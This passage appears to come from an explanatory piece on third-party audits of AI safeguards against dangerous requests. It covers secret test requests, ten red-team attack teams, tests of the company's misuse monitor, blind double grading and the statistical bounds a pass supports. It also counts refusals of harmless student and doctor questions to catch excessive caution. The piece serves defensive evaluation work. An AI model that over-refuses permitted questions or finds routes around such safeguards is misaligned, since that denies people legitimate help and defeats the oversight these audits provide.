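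| Outcome item | Sample | Limit | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 3,000 varied requests that the auditor keeps secret beforehand | No substantially helpful answer | A failure rate below 0.1% for requests like these |
| Skilled attacks | Ten separate teams with two weeks each | No team gets substantial help | Fewer than about 26% of such teams would succeed |
| Detection | 300 staged attempts from ordinary accounts | The company's monitor misses at most five | A miss rate below about 3.5% |

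The auditor, not the developer, writes the requests and sets the limits. Brundage and colleagues ask for this freedom so that auditors do more than validate the company's chosen methods. To check for excessive caution, the auditor also sends the model harmless questions like those biology students and doctors ask, and reports how many it refuses.

Specialists' time limits the sample size. At ten minutes an answer, grading 3,000 answers takes 500 hours. To claim that fewer than one answer in a million is dangerous, an auditor would need three million answers with no dangerous ones among them, which would take 500,000 hours to grade. An AI grader could sort the answers first, but specialists would still have to check whether it had missed any dangerous ones.

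Someone other than the developer then chooses and pays a second team of specialists. Without seeing the first team's verdicts, this team grades every answer that the first team found at all helpful, plus 500 randomly chosen others. Genuine failures should be very rare, so the auditor mixes 100 answers that a separate panel has already judged dangerous into both teams' samples. This provides enough failures for kappa to be informative. If either team misses more than five of the 100, the auditor clarifies the grading rules and both teams grade again. The second team also repeats a random fifth of the attacks.

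The claim fails if the tester, using a route open to ordinary customers, obtains even one answer that both teams judge to give substantial help. If the teams disagree, a third specialist decides. The claim also fails if there is a route around the safeguards, even if nobody has used it yet. If the company refuses access to the records of its internal versions or its alerts, the auditor reports the claim as unconfirmed.

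This strict limit will sometimes fail a good safeguard. One that lets through a single harmful request in 10,000 would produce at least one failure in the 3,000 direct requests about a quarter of the time. That is acceptable when a missed failure could contribute to many deaths. The developer can repair the weakness and try again, but the auditor has to use new requests because the developer might have blocked only the ones that got through.

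If every item passes, the auditor reports the date, the model version and the bounds in the table, along with the changes that would invalidate the finding, such as a new model, a new tool or a looser filter. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a finding lapse automatically when one of its key assumptions no longer holds.
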